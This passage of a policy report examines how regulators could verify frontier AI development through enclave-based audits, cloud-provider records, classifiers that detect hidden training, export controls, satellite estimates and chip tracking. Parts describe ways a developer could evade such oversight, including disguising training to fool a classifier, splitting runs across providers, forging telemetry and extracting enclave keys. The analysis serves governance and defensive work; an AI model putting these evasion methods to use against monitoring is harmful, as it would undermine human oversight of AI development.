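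5. A filter releases only the kinds of result that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as a score for each test.

Controlling the output matters as much as protecting the memory, because a dishonest tester could write a program that copies the weights into its results. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. If the output filter allows one megabyte per test, a single test can release at most a millionth of the weights.

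The limit would restrict honest auditors too. The activations for one token at one layer might consist of 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes at 16 bits each, so the activations for 50 tokens at that layer would use up the megabyte. Auditors would therefore have to train a probe inside the enclave and take out only its scores. This may be enough for some tests. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment, a single hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit of white-box access.

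Agreeing on the output in advance also limits the developer's control over publication. If the filter automatically releases a table of scores, nobody at the company can withhold it after seeing an embarrassing number. But auditors cannot easily follow up on a surprising result, since a new kind of output requires a new agreement. A regulator could settle disagreements about new outputs quickly if the law gave it the authority.

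Developers and researchers have demonstrated several parts of this procedure on a small scale. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI that hid the model from the tester and the test from the model's owner. The pilot used a small public model in place of a commercial one. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) ran benchmarks on a Llama model inside an enclave and produced a signed record that outsiders could verify. Neither project ran a white-box test on a frontier model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI involves the internals of a frontier developer's models, but on terms that OpenAI set.

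Enclaves are also less secure against their owners than the basic description suggests. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could forge certificates. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer has if the audit takes place in its own data centre. A facility run by a third party, with cameras and seals on the machines, would better protect both sides.

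Even with a perfect enclave, the developer has to supply the weights and the code that runs them, then release the key. The certificate can prove that the auditor tested a file with a particular hash, but not that customers use the same file. To check that, the auditor would need certificates from the servers that handle ordinary requests, so that it could compare the hashes. A developer that serves compressed versions would have to declare a hash for each one.

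A law could require developers to use confidential computing in audits, and a regulator would notice a missing key or certificate at once. Confidential computing therefore helps more when a developer tries to deceive the auditor than when it refuses to cooperate. It also cannot reveal a stronger model that the developer never declares. To find one, the regulator would need evidence from outside the audit, such as records of the computing power the developer has bought.

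## Cloud providers as a source of information

Many developers rent the chips they use to train and run their models. To bill customers, a cloud provider has to keep records of who rents its chips, how many they rent and for how long. A regulator could get these records from the provider even if the developer refused to answer questions, as long as the developer rents its chips and the provider is within the regulator's jurisdiction.

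In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. These checks establish who a customer is and, in some schemes, what the customer is doing. The proposal had four parts: a compute threshold that officials would adjust over time, clear rules on which customers to report, enough government staff to run the scheme, and cooperation with other countries. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues then worked out which records providers already hold and what providers could infer from them.

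### What a provider can see

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of chip, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, probably at the cost of slower work |
| Individual machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at the cost of slower work |
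| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Identity is the easiest information for a cloud customer to fake, because a developer can rent chips through a shell company. But very few customers can pay for tens of thousands of chips, so a provider can investigate each of these thoroughly. Banks do this with high-risk customers, tracing the people who ultimately own a company and sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on them. Billing records are harder to distort because the chips are in the provider's building, so a customer using 50,000 chips cannot pretend to be using 500.

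Cloud providers do not look at customers' code or data without permission, unless they have to do so to keep the service running or comply with the law. They therefore cannot tell whether a model was trained on virus genomes, or whether its developer ran the safety tests it promised. At best, a regulator can learn from a provider's records that a company used enough computing power to train a frontier model, which is a good reason to ask for access to that model.

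### Telling training from other work

A regulator looking for an undeclared model needs to know whether a customer is training a model or only running one (inference). An order for tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network is the first clue, since few customers other than AI developers want that. During a large training run, the chips also tend to work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collect such measurements to improve their service.

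Researchers had by then trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs, and these could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that the classifiers would be as accurate in commercial use, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

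Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine measurements a second from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

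Even a 3% false-alarm rate causes problems if hidden training is rare. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large rentals, 20 of which conceal a training run. At these rates, it would catch nearly all of the 20 but also flag about 30 innocent customers, so three flags in five would be wrong. Watching a job for days instead of seconds would remove random errors, but not those caused by a harmless job that always looks like training. A provider could reduce the remaining errors by asking the customer for an explanation before telling the regulator.

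Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. Before it had learned from any disguised examples, it caught only 6% of the training under one disguise. After learning from other disguises, it classified new ones correctly 95.2% of the time on average. It did worst against evasion designed by studying an earlier version of the classifier. One such trick was to run a copy of the classifier and switch to other work whenever the copy put the probability of training at 30% or more. The improved classifier caught between 43% and 87% of attempts using tricks of this kind that were new to it, so providers have reason to keep their classifiers secret.

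The largest test used eight chips, while a frontier training run can use tens of thousands. In the tests that spread disguised training over several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, partly because the traffic between chips provided additional evidence. Energy use is another reason to expect good results at larger scale. Training on a passage takes about three times as much computation as just processing it, and the extra computation uses energy. A developer can hide training among large amounts of other work, but must then rent many more chips or wait much longer for the training to finish.

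These results depend on the measurements being genuine. A cloud customer controls only its own software, so the provider can take the measurements itself. A developer that owns the chips could forge the measurements unless the hardware prevented it.

Power use can reveal what kind of job a chip is running, even without readings from the chip itself. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe to measure the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Readings from a meter for a whole data centre are harder to interpret because they combine the power use of every job in the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models such a reading as one dominant training run on top of many smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. A provider can avoid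 this problem by metering its machines separately.

### How long it takes to reach a threshold

Regulators commonly use the amount of computation in a training run as a rough sign of how capable the model might be. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A provider can estimate the total from its billing records:

number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds

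Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them together would do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| H100 chips at 40% of peak speed | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

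The provider knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but it may have to guess how efficiently the customer used them. At 20% of peak speed, the 100,000 H100 chips would need 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. At 100%, which nobody achieves in practice, they would need 11.6 days, so the provider could conclude that a customer who left after ten days had not reached 10^26. That minimum assumes 16-bit arithmetic and would be about half as long with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast.

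Small assumptions can change the answer a lot. Heim and colleagues illustrated the 10^26 threshold with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. By the formula above, that comes to about 1.6 × 10^26, or roughly 60% over the threshold.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then try to rebut the presumption. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, renting the compute costs about $14 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $140 million for 10^26. The EU therefore covers companies that California and New York leave out, including some whose models will be well behind the frontier.

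European and Californian rules count the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. A cloud provider that hosted only one stage cannot calculate the legal total. The rules also require the developer to do the calculation, so a regulator that relies on them alone still depends on the developer's own figures.

### From customer checks to export controls

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold for reporting training runs at 10^26 FLOP. Owners of clusters that could exceed 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, had to report where the clusters were. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models.

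Commerce proposed a rule for this in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to check the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics objected that such broad checks would do little about cyber threats, invade privacy and make American providers less competitive. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The revocation ended the reporting duties, but the identity checks kept some legal basis because they also rested on an order Trump had signed in 2021.

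California nearly adopted a domestic scheme. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required cluster operators to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a frontier model and to be able to shut down the machines those customers rented. Its successor, SB 53, omitted these duties.

The federal government has since turned to export controls. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Each of these newer chips has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Running at 40% of that speed, the chips together could reach the EU's threshold in about 50 days and California's in about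 500.

In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies headquartered in China, or owned by a parent there, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

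The rule depends on know-your-customer checks by foreign data centres. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of these checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own a data centre's customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not supply enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. The data centre also needs permission to later rent its existing chips to a restricted customer.

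This gives BIS good leverage over a data centre that refuses to answer, because the data centre could lose its supply of chips. It also works in countries where American officials cannot carry out inspections. But the checks mainly establish who owns the customer. They do not produce a report that somebody has trained a large model, and they do not cover American developers.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS now holds that such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Senator McCormick's office said in a December 2025 press release that BIS had "no authority to require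 a license" for remote access. A challenger would probably quote both the old advice and the press release, though neither would bind a court.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument by explicitly extending export controls to remote use. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The bill will lapse in early January unless the Senate acts first. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. Even with a wider definition, the bill would strengthen controls only on foreign customers, so a domestic scheme like Egan and Heim's would still need its own statute.

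### Reporting, verifying and suspending

A cloud provider could report large customers to a regulator, check a developer's claims, or cut off a developer's access to chips. These tasks need different legal powers and safeguards.

| Job | What the provider does | Legal authority needed | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tells the regulator that a customer has passed a threshold | A statute that requires the disclosure | A way to correct errors, and limits on who sees the report |
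| Verifying | Compares the developer's claims with usage records | A statute or the developer's consent | A chance to explain a mismatch before the regulator acts, and no handover of raw logs |
| Suspending | Stops a job or closes an account on official orders | An explicit power with defined grounds | Written reasons, preserved data and a quick appeal |

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that sell computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government unless the customer consents, officials use legal process, or there is an emergency. Officials can get names, payment details and dates of service with a subpoena, but usually need a court order for more detailed records.

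Congress could instead require cloud providers to report regularly. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. On-the-spot demands for further records would be more vulnerable to legal challenge under Patel, the hotel-register case.

Heim and colleagues did not think the laws behind Biden's order could support a complete scheme. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information to assess the country's industries, but they doubted it could support continuous reporting and checking. The emergency powers Biden used for foreign customers depend on a declared national emergency and do not apply to domestic customers.

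Cloud providers can help verify a developer's claims. Suppose a developer declares that its largest training run used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold. The provider's records show that the developer rented 100,000 H100s for 60 days, enough for about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. The developer may have used the rest for experiments, failed runs and inference, so the mismatch justifies further questions but doesn't prove that the developer lied. The provider could send the regulator the total compute without sharing the detailed logs. To check which data the developer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, the provider would need to see the code or use the kind of confidential computing that auditors have tried on small models.

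Providers can already close an account, but they have no general duty to stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. The 2024 proposal would have let Commerce restrict foreign customers only if they had a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Officials could do a lot of damage by misusing a broader power. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 H100s idle costs $4.8 million a day, though the developer can usually resume training from a saved copy. Suspending a service that is already public also hurts its users, some of whom may depend on it. A sensible law would let officials pause training briefly while a judge reviewed the order, and would require stronger evidence before they shut down a service already open to the public.

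Chip counts and dates are sensitive even if no code is shared, because a competitor could use them to work out when a developer will release its next model and how large it will be. This is a particular problem when the cloud provider also competes with the developer.

### Providers with a stake in the outcome

According to *Anthropic secures US$35 billion private loan package backed by Broadcom* (Chang, 2026), Anthropic took out a $35 billion private loan in June 2026 to rent chips that Google had developed with Broadcom. Google sells competing models and has invested in Anthropic. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, and Microsoft has done the same for OpenAI.

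A cloud provider that has invested in a customer loses money if regulators stop that customer from releasing a model. A provider that owns no shares in the customer also loses money, since a customer renting 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each pays it about $1.75 billion a year. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. A provider that competes with its customer is instead tempted to report the customer too readily or use the checks to learn about the customer's plans.

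Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, whistleblower protections, and licences that providers would lose for dishonest reporting. They also raise the possibility of using competition law to limit the closest partnerships. Breaking up a partnership would take years, but a regulator could quickly require the provider to keep its compliance staff separate from the people who build its own models or manage its investments. Regulators could also ask for billing records in a standard form and compare them with other evidence, such as the number of chips the provider has bought.

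When a developer owns its data centres, the regulator has no outside provider to question. Google, Meta and xAI train models on chips they own. Heim and colleagues want reporting rules to cover this internal use, so that a company cannot escape them by claiming to have no customers. But the regulator would then rely on the developer's own report, with no second party to contradict it.

The growing variety of chips causes a smaller technical problem. Nvidia's share of leading developers' future computing deals is 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to a JPMorgan analysis cited by NDTV Profit. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier only on Nvidia chips, so a provider renting out Google's chips would have to collect new examples and repeat the tests.

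### Foreign clouds, split jobs and smaller runs

The BIS rule has some effect on foreign cloud providers because most of them want American chips. It has much less effect on a Chinese provider running Chinese chips, which has no reason to report its customers to the US government. Strict rules in one country may also drive customers to countries with weaker ones. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Governments in some of the countries where Chinese companies rent chips may therefore eventually have such records, though it is unclear whether they would share them with other governments.

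A developer can also split a training run between providers. It could train for ten days on 100,000 H100s at one company, then copy the unfinished model to a second and a third and do the same there. At 40% of peak speed, each company would record about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the 10^26 threshold, but the total would exceed it. Heim and colleagues propose recording how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. Any customer renting 100,000 H100s could cross the threshold within a month, so the provider could report the rental at the start. Providers would still need to share information, since the customer could use a different company name each time.

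Using several providers is technically harder, because the machines have to keep exchanging model updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full 16-bit update is two terabytes, which takes about 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers can exchange updates less often, usually with some loss of efficiency. Each provider could notice the regular traffic to another data centre, but might not recognise the job as part of a larger one. Rahman and Tajdari note that detecting such splitting depends on every provider being able to classify the work on its own chips.

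The hardest cases involve no large training run. A developer can improve an open-weight model with further training, or get better answers from an existing model by using more computing power for each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that these techniques may make the distinction between training and inference unreliable as a basis for regulation. A developer could also copy another company's model by training on its answers. The cloud provider would see only the copying, which takes far less computation than building the original.

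A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, which is 1% of California's threshold. That could be enough to add a dangerous skill to a capable open-weight model. Regulators could lower the threshold to catch such projects, but providers would then have to investigate many ordinary businesses and universities, and most of the reports would concern harmless work.

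## Chips, power use and satellite images as evidence

A developer that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider for a regulator to question, but it still needs a very large building with a lot of electricity. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 MW. Anyone can photograph a site like that from space without the owner's permission. But finding out which chips are inside and what they have been used for requires help from the chip maker, the site's owner or the country where it is located.

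### From a photograph to a power estimate

Epoch AI publishes estimates for large AI data centres and explains how it makes them in its *Methodology*. Epoch AI's researchers find candidate sites through news stories, company announcements and satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

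The cooling equipment is the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the units and their fans, measure them, and look up the likely capacity in a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, the model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it gave 1.5 GW for a building far too small for that, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor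 of 1.4 of the true value.

Documents help to narrow down estimates of a data centre's power. Data centres in the United States usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application often includes the number of generators, the building plans and the owner's name. Some grid operators also announce large new connections. Plans in permits can change, so satellite images are useful for checking what has been built. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

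### Colossus 2, step by step

Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, is second in the November ranking. It is a better worked example than New Carlisle because outside estimates can be compared with the company's disclosure of its chips in a stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the cooling equipment in place by June 2026 could support about 850 MW of IT power.

The next step is to divide by the power each chip needs. According to the filing, the first 110,000 chips and their servers use 210 MW, or 1.91 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 2.18 kW per chip. Each of these chips does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.53 of Nvidia's older H100s, and an H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. The last step is to multiply by the number of seconds in a day and by the share of peak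 speed that the site achieves, assumed here to be between 30% and 50%.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power, within a factor of 1.4 | 607 MW | 850 MW | 1,190 MW |
| Chips, at 2.18 kW each | 279,000 | 390,000 | 546,000 |
| Equivalent number of H100s | 705,000 | 987,000 | 1.38 million |
| Operations per day, at 30%, 40% and 50% of peak | 3.6 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

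The filing describes a total of 440,000 chips, including an expansion that Epoch AI believes is now complete, so the central estimate is about 11% too low. Epoch AI, which also relies on the filing, estimates 946 MW and the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s, or about 7.6 × 10^25 operations a day at 40% of peak. The estimate would be harder to make if the owner were secretive, because the power per chip also came from the filing. Without the filing, an analyst would have to guess the type of chip from what the company is thought to have bought. If the same 850 MW powered H100s, which need about 1.45 kW each on the same basis, the site would hold only 586,000 of them.

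A threefold range is still narrow enough for an overseer to be confident that Colossus 2 could train a frontier model, because at any value in the table the site could pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations within three days. It would be much too wide for policing a treaty that capped each country's total computing power.

The estimate is not evidence that anyone has trained such a model there. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use the site, and the images do not show how they divide it. A drone with a thermal camera can sometimes show whether a building is operating, but chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

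Satellite images are more useful as an early warning. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the first chips were running by October. A regulator that had been watching would have had nearly eight months to ask who would use the site and for what.

### Sites abroad and sites nobody has found

Satellites can photograph data centres in Inner Mongolia as well as they can in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 170 MW and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This estimate is less settled than the one for Memphis. On 6 November, Epoch AI lowered it from 184 MW and the equivalent of 89,000 H100s, and cut its projection for the finished site from 168,000 to 141,000 (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Substations in China are often inside ordinary-looking buildings, and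 public permits are harder to find in many countries than in the United States.

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably outside the database's scope rather than hidden. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and generally those planned for less than about 100 MW, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard design, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

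Experts can disagree about the same sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI found New Carlisle to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the disagreement, because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. A government would need its own analysts to confront another country with such an estimate.

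### Following the chips

Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so an overseer can also estimate how many have been produced and subtract those at known sites to find how many are unaccounted for. Company accounts and trade statistics give rough totals without anyone's consent. Customer lists and serial numbers have to come from the chip maker. For chips that need an export licence, the licence gives the approved destination and user. Epoch AI's coverage estimate is a crude version of this calculation, and its interval of 30% to 79% is too wide to reveal one missing data centre.

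A sales record also goes out of date as soon as somebody resells the chips. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts that Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026, and that their manufacturer, Gigabyte, then confirmed it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. The sales record gave investigators a customer to question, but it was reporters who discovered that the servers had moved.

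Inspections can close this gap, and an inspector with a list of serial numbers needs to check only a random sample of the chips. If 3% of a site's chips are missing, checking 100 serial numbers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.97^100). The inspector needs to choose the numbers on arrival, because an owner who knew them in advance could make sure those chips were present.

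### Checking location from a distance

A trusted server can also help to verify a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shanghai, over 3,500 kilometres away. The method works only if nobody can copy the key from the chip.

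Nvidia's closest product is Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers install on their servers. According to Nvidia, each chip signs measurements of its configuration, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values to confirm that the chip is genuine and unaltered. This check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. When Nvidia first described the software in 2025, installation was voluntary and the company said it could not switch chips off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

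On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programme. Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", will have to use the Fleet Intelligence software so that Nvidia can verify the chips' identity and location during American government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than a quarter of the number at Colossus 2. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that the company disclosed no penalties for customers that fail to comply.

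Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) found no start date in the announcement and cites an estimate from the think tank CSET that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but not two data centres in the same city. A smuggler would presumably remove the software, but if reporting is compulsory, an inspector has a reason to visit when a chip stops reporting.

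### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would legally require checks of this kind for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose agreement was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

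The Act requires less than the label "chip-tracking" law suggests. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply with the committee's version, which leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. An attestation is only a signed statement from the customer. Eastland describes the text going into the defence bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so a supplier might still be able to comply by keeping good inventory records.

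The committee's version gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. It also referred to "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) criticises this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because a site with advance notice could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could address it with unannounced visits. Staffing may be a bigger problem. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to create work for ten more full-time employees, who would have little time to visit data centres around the world.

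The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

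### Chips that record what they train

All of these methods count or locate chips but don't show what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips keep evidence of the models they train, so that an inspector could later compare it with what the developer had declared. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.)

1. From time to time, built-in software on each chip takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory and stores a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier for audits.
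2. For every large training run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the data, code, settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their stored hashes. The developer has to match each hash to a declared run.
4. The inspector repeats a short stretch of that run, starting from one saved copy, to check that it really produces the next.
5. Officials track who owns the chips, so that nobody can quietly assemble a large number outside the scheme.

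The inspector needs to check only a small sample of chips. If a developer uses 1% of the chips at Colossus 2 for a secret run, and each of those chips has stored at least one hash from the run, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 40% of peak speed, the secret run would take over four months to reach 10^26 operations, which leaves time for several inspections.

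A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, so developers could let inspectors collect hashes without much risk. Repeating part of the training is riskier because it uses the real data and weights, so it would have to take place on computers that both sides trust. Even an honest repeat may give slightly different weights, and therefore a completely different hash, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The scheme therefore needs either tightly controlled arithmetic or a tolerance for small differences, and a dishonest developer could exploit a generous tolerance.

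Developers might also invent a plausible transcript for a run that never happened. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed checks against this and tested them on small language models. Nobody has publicly shown that such checks work on a frontier training run, and no chip maker has announced a product with Shavit's snapshots.

### Designs that do not rely on one safeguard

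Chinese and American inspectors would have little reason to trust hashes from each other's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by combining six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices, attached to the chips, that the inspecting country could help design. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

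If each of the six layers missed half of all violations, independently of the others, all six would miss the same violation less than 2% of the time (0.5^6). But some failures would coincide, since a government that turned inspectors away would disable both the monitoring devices and the on-site chip checks. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

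Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) go further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposing an extra processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that would monitor how an AI chip is used and could enforce agreed rules. This would make the device far more powerful than one that only keeps records, and its owner would worry about who controlled the rules. Some simpler parts, such as the power probe and the classifier described in the previous section, exist as small prototypes.

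| Mechanism | Whose help it needs | Status in December 2026 | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public permits | Nobody's | In use | Rough electrical and computing capacity |
| Published sales and trade figures | Nobody's | In use | Rough number of chips sold |
| Customer lists and serial numbers | Chip maker | In use | First buyer |
| Location software | Chip maker and site owner | Available free, installed on a minority of chips | Approximate location of genuine chips |
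| Site inspection | Site owner and usually the host state | In use for export controls | Which chips are present |
| Power probes and activity classifiers | Site owner | Small prototypes | Whether a chip is training a model |
| Stored hashes and training transcripts | Chip maker, site owner and host state | Transcript checks tried on small models, the rest proposed | Whether a run matches what the developer declared |
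| Tamper-resistant processor that enforces rules | Chip maker, site owner and host state | Proposed | Whether the chips follow agreed rules |

Only methods in the first three rows still work if a developer refuses to cooperate. All of these except the customer lists of foreign chip makers also work on developers abroad. The other rows require help, which a government can sometimes obtain by making it a condition of buying chips, as the Chip Security Act would. This gives the United States influence over a Malaysian data centre with Nvidia chips, but almost none over Horinger, which runs on Huawei chips.

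### Old chips, small sites and dangerous skills

New features will take years to reach most chips in use. A law that required better location checks from 2028 would do little about an H100 sold in 2023 and still running in a foreign warehouse. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it probably wouldn't cover a chip already abroad until that chip changed hands or moved. Software updates could add some functions to older chips, but the owner would have to install them, and an owner with something to hide could decline.

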